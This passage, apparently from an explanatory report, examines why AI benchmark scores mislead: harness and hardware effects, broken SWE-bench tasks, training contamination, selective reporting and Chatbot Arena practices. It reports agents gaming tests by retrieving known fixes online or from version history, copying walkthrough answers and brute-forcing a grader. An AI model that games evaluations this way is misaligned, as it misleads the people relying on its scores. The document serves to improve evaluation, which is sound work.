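The engineers also checked SWE-bench, running 227 problems ten times each. Increasing the memory fivefold raised the score by only 1.54 points, which makes sense because those tasks need less memory. The effect went in the same direction for other Claude models, but Anthropic hasn't rigorously tested other companies' models.

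Anthropic advises scepticism about leads below 3 points on such benchmarks until the evaluators have documented and matched their set-ups. The firm's two-point lead is below that threshold. If each developer tested its own model on its own machines, differences between the machines could account for the whole lead. Evaluators can fix much of this by publishing both the resources they guarantee for each task and the resource level at which they shut it down. They can set these two levels so that a model scores about the same at either. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a shutdown level of three times the recommended resources meets that condition.

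### The software around the model

The choice of harness can matter far more than the machine. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from the papers' code and data. The Princeton team behind it first ran every model with its own harness, CORE-Agent. After an outside researcher, Nicholas Carlini, suggested using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, the team compared the two. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* gives the results, before any correction of grading errors:

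| Model | With CORE-Agent | With Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |

Opus 4.1 came first with one harness and last with the other. The benchmark has only 45 tasks, so Opus 4.1's nine-point drop could be chance, but the 36-point rise for Opus 4.5 is too large to be. The team isn't sure of the cause. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones.

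The test set-up also affects scores on coding benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks, Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standard harness and 55.4% with Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). That 9.5-point gap is much larger than many announced improvements.

The harness changes model rankings more on some benchmarks than on others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures whether different harnesses put the same models in a similar order. Reliability was 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, a test of using websites, and 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, though both estimates are very uncertain (the 95% range for OnlineMind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577). Even on CORE-Bench Hard, the most stable benchmark in the study, Opus 4.1 ranked first with one harness and last with another.

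Comparing the models themselves therefore requires results from several harnesses. A buyer usually just wants to know how well the model works with the harness its staff will use. Testing that may cost less than people expect. Princeton's results page for *Claude Code* lists the cost of running CORE-Bench Hard as $87 for Opus 4.5 and $332 for Opus 4.1.

### Prompt format and token budget

Prompts for simpler tests often include a few worked examples before the question. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing only the character that separates these examples can shift accuracy by 30 points.

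Some of this apparent sensitivity comes from the grader, though. A new layout might lead a model to write "the answer is B" instead of "B", and a program that looks for an exact match may then mark a right answer wrong. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) compared the rankings of four open models under different prompt wordings. The rankings had a correlation of 0.31 with rigid matching and 0.92 when another language model judged the answers. An evaluator can check for this problem with little effort by running a small sample of questions in several formats and reading the answers marked wrong.

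Evaluators also limit how many tokens an agent may use. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested models with a range of token budgets and reported the results in *More compute, more capability*. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on software tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro. Tasks that take people longer also tend to take agents more tokens, so a low limit cuts off the longest tasks first. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones did, so a low limit can hide part of a new model's lead.

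Extra tokens don't always help. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running its code. If a score is still rising when the budget runs out, it is only a lower limit on what the model can do. But for a firm that would never pay for 10 million tokens per task, the relevant score is the one at the budget it would pay for.

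Few evaluators document their set-up as fully as the research group Epoch AI. The methodology page for its *SWE-bench Verified* results lists the tools, the token limits and the 16 tasks, out of 500, that Epoch leaves out because they don't run reliably on its machines. In February 2026, Epoch upgraded its harness, environments and token limits and re-tested key models. Their scores rose significantly, although the models had not changed. A chart mixing results from before and after the upgrade would have shown progress that came partly from the new set-up.

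### Two coding benchmarks and their faults

Even with a perfect set-up, some tasks are impossible to pass honestly. The best-documented cases come from SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark built from bug reports in public software projects and the tests that came with the original fixes. The model doesn't see these tests, which a developer wrote to check one particular fix, not every reasonable fix.

OpenAI tried to solve this problem in 2024. It had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers on each task, and kept 500 good ones as SWE-bench Verified. Developers then used the benchmark in almost every major model release. But in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI said that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

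The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were causing the slowdown. It chose 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which does not appear in the bug report, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. Another task describes one bug in a mathematics library, but its tests also check the fixes for two others.

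OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because o3 struggled with them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. 59.4% of 138 is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%. If OpenAI's count is right, a model that fixed every bug as described, but couldn't guess the hidden requirements, would score about 84%, and the best models were already scoring close to that.

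OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. The next day, a LessWrong post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, urged them not to. Its author had audited 100 random tasks with Claude's help and found that many of the tests hardly checked the requested feature. One task was to let users register without an email address, but both of its tests supplied one. In another, the tests dated from before the project's developers corrected a mistake, so an agent had to reproduce the mistake to pass.

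The best score on Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI published its own audit of the benchmark, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. OpenAI ran an automated filter over the prompts, tests and models' attempts, which flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. It then reviewed these tasks in two ways. In one review, AI agents examined each task several times, with access to the code and the ability to run the tests, and a researcher made the final judgement. Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each task, forming their own view before seeing the filter's analysis. The agents and researcher counted 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers counted 249 (34.1%).

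OpenAI sorted the faults into four types. Overly strict tests require details the prompt never mentions, as with `get_annotation`. Underspecified prompts leave out something that the tests check and that a model couldn't reasonably infer. Low-coverage tests check so little that an incomplete fix can pass. Misleading prompts steer the model toward a wrong solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task that asked for a single space when the hidden test required two.

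OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. The true share may well be higher, because nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag. The filter relied on how models failed, which makes it better at finding tests that are too strict than too lenient. That might explain why lenient tests were the most common problem in the LessWrong audit, which drew its tasks at random, but affected only 4% to 9% of the benchmark in OpenAI's audit.

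Datacurve, which has a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, also audited Pro. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve found the automatic graders gave the wrong verdict on roughly a third of the attempts it reviewed. Datacurve has an interest in that result, but OpenAI published a similar one even though it had to retract its own advice to do so.

### What 80% means when 30% of the tasks are broken

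If 30% of the tasks are broken, 70% are sound. A model that solved every sound task would get 70 points from them, so at least 10 points of an 80.3% score must come from broken tasks. The minimum depends on whose count is right:

| Count of broken tasks | Sound tasks | Least that broken tasks add to a score of 80.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 200 (agents and researcher) | 72.6% | 7.7 points |
| About 30% (OpenAI's overall estimate) | 70% | 10.3 points |
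| 249 (engineers) | 65.9% | 14.4 points |

The real figure is probably higher, since no model is likely to solve every sound task. If the model solved 90% of the sound tasks, it would get 63 points from those tasks and 17 from broken ones, so it would have passed more than half of the broken tasks.

A model can pass a broken task without having seen the answer. A low-coverage test will pass a half-finished fix, and a model can sometimes guess the name that a strict test requires. Leaving out the tasks with low-coverage tests shows roughly how much of the score those tests can't explain. By either count, about 24% of Pro's tasks are still broken after that, because their tests require something the prompt doesn't mention or even contradicts. A model that followed its instructions and never guessed right would score at most about 76%. The other four points or so of the score must come from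 lucky guesses, or from the model already knowing the answer or finding it during the test.

This is also why a benchmark can saturate well below 100%. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its scores are near the highest observed and the top models are too close to separate statistically. If the top models are indistinguishable but still far from the ceiling, progress has stalled but the benchmark is not saturated. On a benchmark where 76% is the highest score possible without recalling leaked answers, two excellent models might both score about 75%, and a third might score 82% because it has memorized more of the original fixes.

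Faulty tasks matter more as models improve. If 5% of a benchmark's tasks reject every correct answer, those tasks account for one in 16 failures by a model that scores 20%, but half the failures by a model that scores 90%. When the Princeton team built CORE-Bench, the best agent scored about 20%, and hardly anyone noticed problems with the grading. The team had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a range based on the results. When all three runs gave exactly the same number, the range shrank to a single point, and the grader rejected answers that differed only by rounding. Some instructions were also ambiguous. The team accepted Opus 4.5's answers on eight affected tasks and dropped a ninth, which had become impossible because a dataset was no longer online. The model's score rose from 78% to 95%.

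Image recognition has the same problem. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) re-examined labels with human and AI judges and found that, on one benchmark, 42% to 48% of the errors made by the five most accurate models were on images with a wrong label. Accepting the corrected labels raised the best model's score from 42.2% to 55.5%, yet none of the top ten models moved by more than one place. That is reassuring for someone who only wants to pick the best model, though rankings may be less stable on coding benchmarks, where some models may know the hidden requirements and others may not.

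### Answers in the training data

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, is hard to avoid with SWE-bench because its bugs and fixes come from popular public projects. OpenAI became suspicious when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that the audit had found almost impossible. One of them requires a parameter called `edit_only` that the bug report doesn't clearly specify. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

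OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each task, with up to 15 attempts to draw out details. All three could reproduce parts of some tasks or fixes from memory. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave the exact text of a fix. This proves that the models had seen some of the material, but it doesn't show how much that raised their scores. The same check on SWE-Bench Pro found fewer and milder cases.

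Estimating how leaked answers affect scores requires access to the training data, which most companies keep secret, but Olmo 3's is public. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched a 1% sample of its main training data and all the data from its later training stages. They looked for examples that pose the same problem as a test question in different words or code, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. A program first found the training examples closest in meaning to each question, and a language model then judged which were duplicates.

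Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one such duplicate for every question in the programming benchmark MBPP, and for 76% of the problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. Developers usually filter their data by looking for long stretches of matching text, but none of the filters that the researchers tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. They also found exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in data used to train Olmo 3. Olmo 3's developers have since fixed that.

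To measure the effect on scores, the researchers used MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, because they had found nothing like it in the Olmo data they searched. They split its 250 questions in half and wrote four new versions of each question in one half. They then trained three models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on 10,000 examples that included these 500 rewritten questions. For comparison, they trained the same models on 10,000 examples without them. The models trained on the rewritten questions scored higher even on the half of MuSR not used in training, by 11.4 points for Olmo 3 and Qwen3.5 and 9.9 points for Qwen3.

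Training on one half of MuSR's questions improved the models' scores on the other half, so holding back some of a benchmark's questions is not enough to prevent inflated scores. Olmo 3 did not improve on a different mystery-solving test, but its score there was close to guessing, so this is weak evidence that the gain was confined to MuSR.

The result has other limits. The researchers chose four versions per question because they estimated that each MBPP question has about four duplicates in every 10,000 training examples. But they rewrote 125 MuSR questions at once, so the rewrites made up one in 20 training examples, which is a lot for a single benchmark. Part of Olmo 3's 11.4 points came from the comparison model getting worse during training. In separate experiments, rewritten ZebraLogic puzzles hardly helped and sometimes hurt. Rewritten MBPP questions also raised the score on HumanEval,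 another programming test, from 55.3% to 67.0%, which suggests the model was learning to program more than it was learning a test.

Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a second benchmark from the same field next to each main one. If a new model gains ten points on a famous test but does not improve on a similar, obscure one, its developer has probably trained it, deliberately or not, on something close to the famous test. The comparison requires only one extra test run and works even when the training data is secret.

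### Answers found during the test

An agent with internet access can look up answers that were not in its training data, even if the benchmark was released after the model. CAISI, the AI testing centre within NIST, treats this as a separate problem from training contamination, and filtering the training data does not prevent it. CAISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 read online walkthroughs of hacking challenges and submitted the answers. Some agents found an answer that somebody had accidentally left in a configuration file.

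Agents can also pass without solving the task. In one of CAISI's tests, a model had to exploit a specific software flaw to make a server stop responding. GPT-4o instead kept sending the server random data until it stopped responding, and the grader counted that as a success.

In the logs that CAISI published in December 2025, successful cheating was fairly rare. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 was the only model to pass by looking up newer code, and it did so on 2 of 498 tasks. Six months later, the company Cursor reported far more of it. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes how Cursor had an AI auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max, one for each public task in SWE-Bench Pro. The auditor saw the problem and everything the agent did, but not whether the attempt passed. It judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved the known fix instead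 of working it out. Usually the agent had found the fix on the public web. In 9% of all attempts, it had searched the project's version history, which came with the task and included later changes.

Cursor then blocked both sources by removing the version history until grading and cutting off internet access, except to approved sites from which agents could install software packages. Opus 4.8 Max's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The score of an older model, Opus 4.6, fell by less than a percentage point.

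Cursor sells Composer in competition with Claude and promotes a private benchmark, so it gains if people distrust the public ones. But its own model's score fell the most, which makes it hard to dismiss the result as marketing. The 63% depends on one AI auditor's judgement, while the falls in score are direct measurements. Cursor also used older copies of the tasks, and the maintainers of SWE-bench have since removed the later history from their tasks. Jain adds that the size of the effect depends on the prompt, and that agents searched for fixes more often when Cursor told them to work without stopping.

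The two results for Opus 4.8 Max also show that a model may retrieve answers it doesn't need. By the auditor's count, the model retrieved the fix in about 400 of its 637 successes. If all of those had depended on the fix, its score would have dropped by about 55 points, not 14. So the model could apparently have solved about three-quarters of them without it. Anthropic found something similar when it corrected Claude Opus 4.6's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. The model had found leaked answers to 11 questions. With the leaks blocked, it still got eight of them right, and its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

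Even so, retrieval can change which model looks better. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark, Composer 2.5 led Opus 4.6 by 2.8 points with open access and trailed it by 4.5 points with access sealed. A firm choosing between the two would have picked a different model depending on this one harness setting.

### Checks, and what they cost

The most useful check is to read transcripts, the records of everything an agent did during a test, because they can reveal crashes, unfair tests and copied answers. Nobody can read thousands by hand, so evaluators have a language model flag suspicious ones for people to look at. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* points to a free tool for this, Inspect Scout, and to a guide that CAISI wrote with AISI and others. The process mainly takes computing time for the model to read the transcripts and staff time to confirm what it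 flags. Buyers often can't get a developer's transcripts, so they have to run the test themselves.

The next step is to audit the failures, starting with the questions that every model fails. *MMGist* (2026) ran 12 models on 23,250 questions about images from 18 benchmarks. No model could answer 695 of the questions, and a manual check found that 27.8% of those were defective. Starting there saves a lot of effort, but a thorough audit still takes a lot of work. OpenAI's audit needed 1,430 reviews by software engineers, five for each of 286 tasks. Auditors should also check some successes, because a test that accepts bad work won't show up among the failures.

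Sealing off a test costs little money. Epoch AI already blocks the network and deletes later version history for SWE-bench Verified. However, some tasks won't run without a connection, and a sealed test can't measure how well an agent uses the web, even though the job may require it. Sealing also doesn't remove what a model remembers from training.

Fresh or private tasks deal with both kinds of leak, but they take the most work to create. *Introducing FrontierCode*, from Cognition, a company that sells coding agents, reports that project maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task in its benchmark. At that rate, 100 tasks would take one person about two years, and a score of 80% on them would still have a standard error of 4 points. Datacurve's DeepSWE has 113 new tasks, whose solutions its authors never added to the public projects, and Epoch AI notes that agents attempt them without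 internet access. A firm with private code can build a test with less work by using bugs its staff have already fixed. Once it sends those bugs to an outside model, though, they stay private only if the provider doesn't train on them.

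## Reading the results a developer announces

The firm choosing between the 78% and 80% models probably found the 80% score on the developer's launch page. The score may be accurate and the test sound, but the developer chose which results to publish and left others out. Hype here means a claim stronger than its published evidence. A developer can hype a model without publishing a false number or intending to mislead anyone, and the model may still be the best one available.

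### Choosing which benchmarks to show

Suppose a developer tests its model and an equally good rival on 20 benchmarks, and chance alone decides which model scores higher on each. The developer's model will lead on about ten. If the launch table includes only those ten, every score in it will be correct, and the developer's model will appear to be better than its rival.

Baack and colleagues recorded which benchmark results 11 large developers chose to report in 2025. They found 231 benchmarks across 139 model releases. Only one developer reported results for 63.2% of these benchmarks, and 38.5% appeared in a single release. The most popular benchmark, the mathematics exam AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of announcements, and the fifteenth most popular in 16%. A buyer comparing two announcements will often find few benchmarks in common.

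These figures don't prove that developers hid bad results. Some of the benchmarks were new or specialised, and nobody outside the companies knows which tests they ran but didn't report. Baack and colleagues read only the announcements, not the model cards, the technical documents where developers usually put safety results. But the developers had fully or partly created 36 of the benchmarks they used to report their own models' results.

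Developers also seemed willing to keep reporting scores on benchmarks with known faults. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a hard academic test. More than 60% of the exam's appearances in that year's announcements came after this report, roughly the share one would expect if it had made no difference.

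### Choosing the best of many

Developers often finish training with several candidate versions of a model, test them all, and release the one that scores best. Suppose *N* versions are equally good, and chance spreads their scores around a common average μ with a standard deviation of σ. The best score will then on average be

$$E[\text{best score}] = \mu + c_N\,\sigma$$

where *c* depends only on the number of versions, if the scores are independent and follow a bell curve:

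| Versions tested | Average lead of the best score over the common average |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 standard deviations |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

A single score has a 2.3% chance of landing more than two standard deviations above the average. If a developer tests 27 versions of a model, the chance that at least one score does is 46%. Going from one version to five raises the expected best score slightly more than going from five to 50.

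In the firm's comparison, each model contributed about 1.2 points of noise (the paired standard error of 1.7 points, divided by √2). A developer that tested 27 versions averaging 78% and published the best would report about 80.4%, a gain of 2.4 points, which is more than the new model's lead. This assumes the versions disagree with each other as often as the firm's two models did. Versions of one model are usually more alike, which would make the gain smaller.

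The same thing happens when a developer reruns one model and keeps the best run. With the 1.5-point standard deviation that Bjarnason and colleagues found for coding agents, the best of ten runs would beat the average run by 2.3 points. An ordinary error bar doesn't account for this, because its formula is valid only if the developer picked the model and the run before seeing any scores.

### Meta's 27 versions

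The best-known case of such selection comes from the voting site Chatbot Arena, whose operators let developers see private results and publish only the version they liked. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed 2 million of the site's contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They also sampled live contests from January to March 2025 to identify models that developers were testing under hidden names. They found 27 from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. In the conference version, they add that the provider with 27 private versions published one, which ranked second on the leaderboard.

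Singh and colleagues then tried this themselves, entering the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names without telling the operators. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says the gap between the two copies' scores is ordinary noise because their confidence intervals overlap. That is true, as each interval extends about 20 points either way. But it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who can publish the higher of two scores benefits from this noise.

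The two sides disagree more seriously about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues simulated it and reported a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions but only about 50 from testing 20, two figures that are inconsistent. LMArena objects that they chose the spread between versions arbitrarily, and that this choice determines the result. Its own estimate is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation supports LMArena. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models and no ties, the standard error is about 6 points, and the best of 50 tests would on average score about 2.25 standard errors too high, or 14 points. Ties would lower that figure.

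Part of the disagreement is about what counts as inflation. Suppose the true scores of 27 versions vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, and luck adds noise with a standard deviation of 6. The top-scoring version will score about 23 points above the average, of which about 17 are real and 6 are luck. New votes after release will remove the 6 points of luck. LMArena considers the other 17 a good thing, because a benchmark should help developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues reply, in effect, that a developer who enters only one version doesn't get that help. In another of their simulations, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one because only the weaker family's developer could choose among several versions.

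Whether access was unequal is harder to settle. LMArena says that any developer could test privately and that its rules had been public since March 2024, but it also promised to state explicitly that everyone may test several versions. Singh works for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. LMArena says it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI.

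Even a real gain in votes may not help a buyer. In April 2025, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was customised for human preference (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena then added the publicly available version separately. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, increasing the share of Arena conversations in a model's training data from zero to 70% raised its win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test built from Arena questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena notes that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the gain might not carry over to human votes.

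The operators have since changed some of their rules. Under Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the site marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. A developer that publishes a score before the model's general release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. The site also keeps a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found 205 models that had almost stopped appearing in contests, when the official list had 47.

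Developers can still test private versions with no fixed limit on the number, and withdraw any of them without publishing the results. Singh and colleagues had asked the operators to publish every result and suggested a limit of three versions at a time. The preliminary label deals with luck in the long run, but people read most about a model in the week it comes out, when its score is still preliminary.

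### Comparing unlike settings

A launch table can also mislead by putting scores from different harnesses side by side. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules by playing. ARC Prize, the foundation behind it, uses a deliberately plain harness for every model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why two of the company's staff thought this harness understated the ability of their GPT-5.6 Sol model.

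The harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of play exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI's own products keep the reasoning and summarise old material instead of deleting it. With those two settings on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

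According to The Decoder, ARC Prize answered that a standard set-up without any provider's special settings keeps the comparison fair. Both positions make sense, because buying a model calls for a different set-up from comparing it with a rival. A table can serve either purpose, as long as it doesn't use the developer's harness for one model and the plain harness for another.

### Broad names for narrow tests

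Developers also decide what to call the ability that a benchmark measures. LiveCodeBench's creators describe it as a programming test, but Baack and colleagues found that only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as a coding benchmark. Others listed it under reasoning or agent abilities, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence" between releases.

Scores on tests of general knowledge and reasoning are even easier to misread. At least one of the five most popular tests of this kind appeared in 74.5% of announcements. One of the five, GPQA Diamond, is 47% chemistry, 43% physics and 10% biology. Another, Humanity's Last Exam, is 41% mathematics. MMLU is broader, with a third of its questions from science, technology and mathematics. A high score on GPQA Diamond is good evidence that a model can answer difficult science questions. But if a launch page lists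 that score under "reasoning", a law firm may expect good legal reasoning, which the test doesn't cover.

### How much an outsider can check

Readers could correct for much of this if developers published their settings and other people repeated the tests. To see how often this happens, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. It first checked whether each result came with the minimum someone would need to rerun the test: the temperature and the output limit, plus the harness, the evaluation plan and its limits if the model worked as an agent. This short list doesn't even include the hardware, yet at least one item was missing for 96.5% of results, counting each combination of model, benchmark and metric once.

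The gap was widest in developers' own reports. Across 180 pairs of model and benchmark for which both the developer and an outside evaluator had published results, the outside evaluators reported 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers reported none.

Second sources are also rare, as only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the pairs. Reuel and colleagues found differences above 5% in 51.9% of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same metric, but in only 7.2% of all the pairs with more than one reporting party. The 5% threshold also doesn't account for the size of the test. On a test of 100 questions, two careful evaluators could easily differ by five points because of randomness in the model's answers. So the 51.9% is a good reason to look for a second source before relying on a published score, but it doesn't mean that half of all published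 scores are wrong.

### Why developers publish what they do

Developers have ordinary reasons for some of these practices. Scores often keep shifting in the last hours before a launch because the final version of the model, the harness and the grading are all still changing. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI made this point to Fortune. If a company waited for every score to settle and for outsiders to repeat every test, it would release its models much later.

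A launch page also shows only some of the benchmarks a company runs internally. Few readers would want all the results, but the company should still publish them in an appendix. Otherwise, someone reading a launch page with ten benchmarks can't tell whether the company chose them from 12 or from 100.

A developer may leave a rival's cell in a launch table empty because it couldn't get a fair score, and it can explain this in a footnote. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, several independent testers could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 because it refused some prompts or passed them to a weaker model.

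### Six questions for a launch table

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, has 40 rows of results comparing it with GPT-5.6 Sol, three Claude models and one Gemini model. A buyer can ask the same questions of any such table:

1. Which rows support the headline claim?
2. Which competitors are missing, and why?
3. Did all the models in a row run under the same settings?
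4. Is the score the best of several attempts or settings?
5. What does the test measure, whatever its name?
6. Has anyone outside the company obtained a similar result?

OpenAI calls Astra the best model for software engineering to date. Astra leads in three of the six coding rows and trails a Claude model in the other three. Most of the margins are tiny. It trails Claude Fable 5 by 0.2 points on the main FrontierCode test and leads on DeepSWE by 0.3 points, about a third of one task if the test still has its original 113 tasks. The largest lead, about six points, is on OpenAI's internal test of database migration. These results support a claim that Astra is one of the best coding models. The software firm would do better to choose among the leaders by price and by results on its own code.

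The announcement also calls Astra the world's most intelligent and aligned model, where "aligned" means that it acts as its users and makers intend. But on the broad Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which OpenAI includes in the table, Astra scores 61.2, below Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.7. Six rows cover alignment, and only one, an internal test, includes any other company's model. Astra's failure rate on that test was 2.4%, against 9.5% for the best Claude model, but a single internal test is weak evidence that Astra is the most aligned model in the world. OpenAI also says in the text that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's, though the table has no row for this.

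Thirteen of the 40 rows have no score from another company, and Fable 5.1 is missing from 23. According to a footnote, three of its scores are missing because the Fable models refuse most of the questions in those biology and chemistry tests. Astra leads in 21 of the 27 rows that include a competitor and ties in one. That is a strong record, even allowing for the fact that OpenAI could choose the rows.

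The most widely repeated comparison was on ARC-AGI-3, where the table gives Astra 99.9% and Sol 7.8%. A footnote says that Astra ran with OpenAI's own harness, but not that Sol's score came from the plain one. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's results with both, at each level of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Plain harness | OpenAI's settings |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
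| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, still a very large improvement. The Next Web (2026) printed 99.9% beside 7.8% in its launch coverage and later acknowledged the mistake. It also reports that Claude Opus 5, listed at 30.2% in OpenAI's table, cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia. This benchmark may therefore no longer separate the best models when they have the right harness.

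According to a note under OpenAI's table, each score is the highest at any effort level. On ARC-AGI-3, this made very little difference. The published page used the 99.9% from high effort, while the draft OpenAI sent to journalists gave 98.6%, which matches the score at maximum effort. But on other tests, the highest-scoring effort level may be slower or more expensive than the one a customer would choose.

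The names of the tests can also mislead. The "AGI" in ARC-AGI-3 stands for artificial general intelligence, but ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra has reached it, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Astra's rate on OpenAI's "internal hallucination benchmark" is 4.2%, but that benchmark appears to measure false claims about the model's own capabilities. The Next Web reports that Astra's hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis's knowledge benchmark was 51%, down from 92% for Sol. A buyer who saw only the 4.2% figure might badly misjudge how often Astra invents facts.

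Some rows, including ARC Prize's, have outside results, but the internal tests don't. Reuel and a Stanford colleague, Mike Hardy, looked up the hallucination benchmark in Astra's system card, the technical document that accompanies the model, and found that the card didn't even give the number of test items.

Some figures also changed after publication. The Next Web reports that Fortune compared saved copies of the page and found five altered metrics. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back, and Fable 5.1's score on the mathematics test FrontierMath went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations have a few points of noise, depending on the model version, the harness and the run. Astra stayed well ahead on FrontierMath, but a change of nearly ten points in a rival's score would have reversed the order in most of the coding rows. Chen suggests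 that companies should have to say what changed whenever they revise a published figure.

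## Claims that an ability has appeared suddenly

Some announcements claim that a new model can do something earlier models couldn't do at all. Buyers may pay extra for such an ability. Developers also need to know whether their next, larger model could have a dangerous ability that tests on smaller models didn't reveal. AI researchers call these abilities emergent, and since 2022 they have argued about whether the suddenness comes from the models or from the way people score them.

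### Three meanings of "emergent"

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) found that researchers use "emergent" in several ways. The word can mean that an ability appears sharply, with every model below some size scoring near zero and larger ones scoring well. It can also mean that nobody predicted the ability. Some papers call legal reasoning or reasoning by analogy emergent just because no developer explicitly trained the model for it.

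An ability is often sudden in one of these senses but not another. A runner who gets steadily faster will go from never breaking four minutes for the mile to usually breaking it, and a coach with a stopwatch can see that coming. An ability can also grow slowly for years and still surprise everyone because nobody tested for it. For safety, the unpredicted abilities are the worrying ones, because a developer can prepare for a sharp jump if it knows roughly when to expect it.

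The current use of "emergent" goes back to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which applies it to abilities that only the larger models have. The paper adds that nobody could therefore have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models. In one of its examples, a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion.

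Wei and colleagues also noted that exact-match grading may have hidden gradual progress in their own examples, because it gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. On six of their tasks, small models were getting better at predicting the right answer while their scores stayed near the level of guessing. However, some of the jumps came from tasks where the model only had to choose a category, and they thought the lack of partial credit was at best an incomplete explanation for those.

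### How strict scoring can produce a jump

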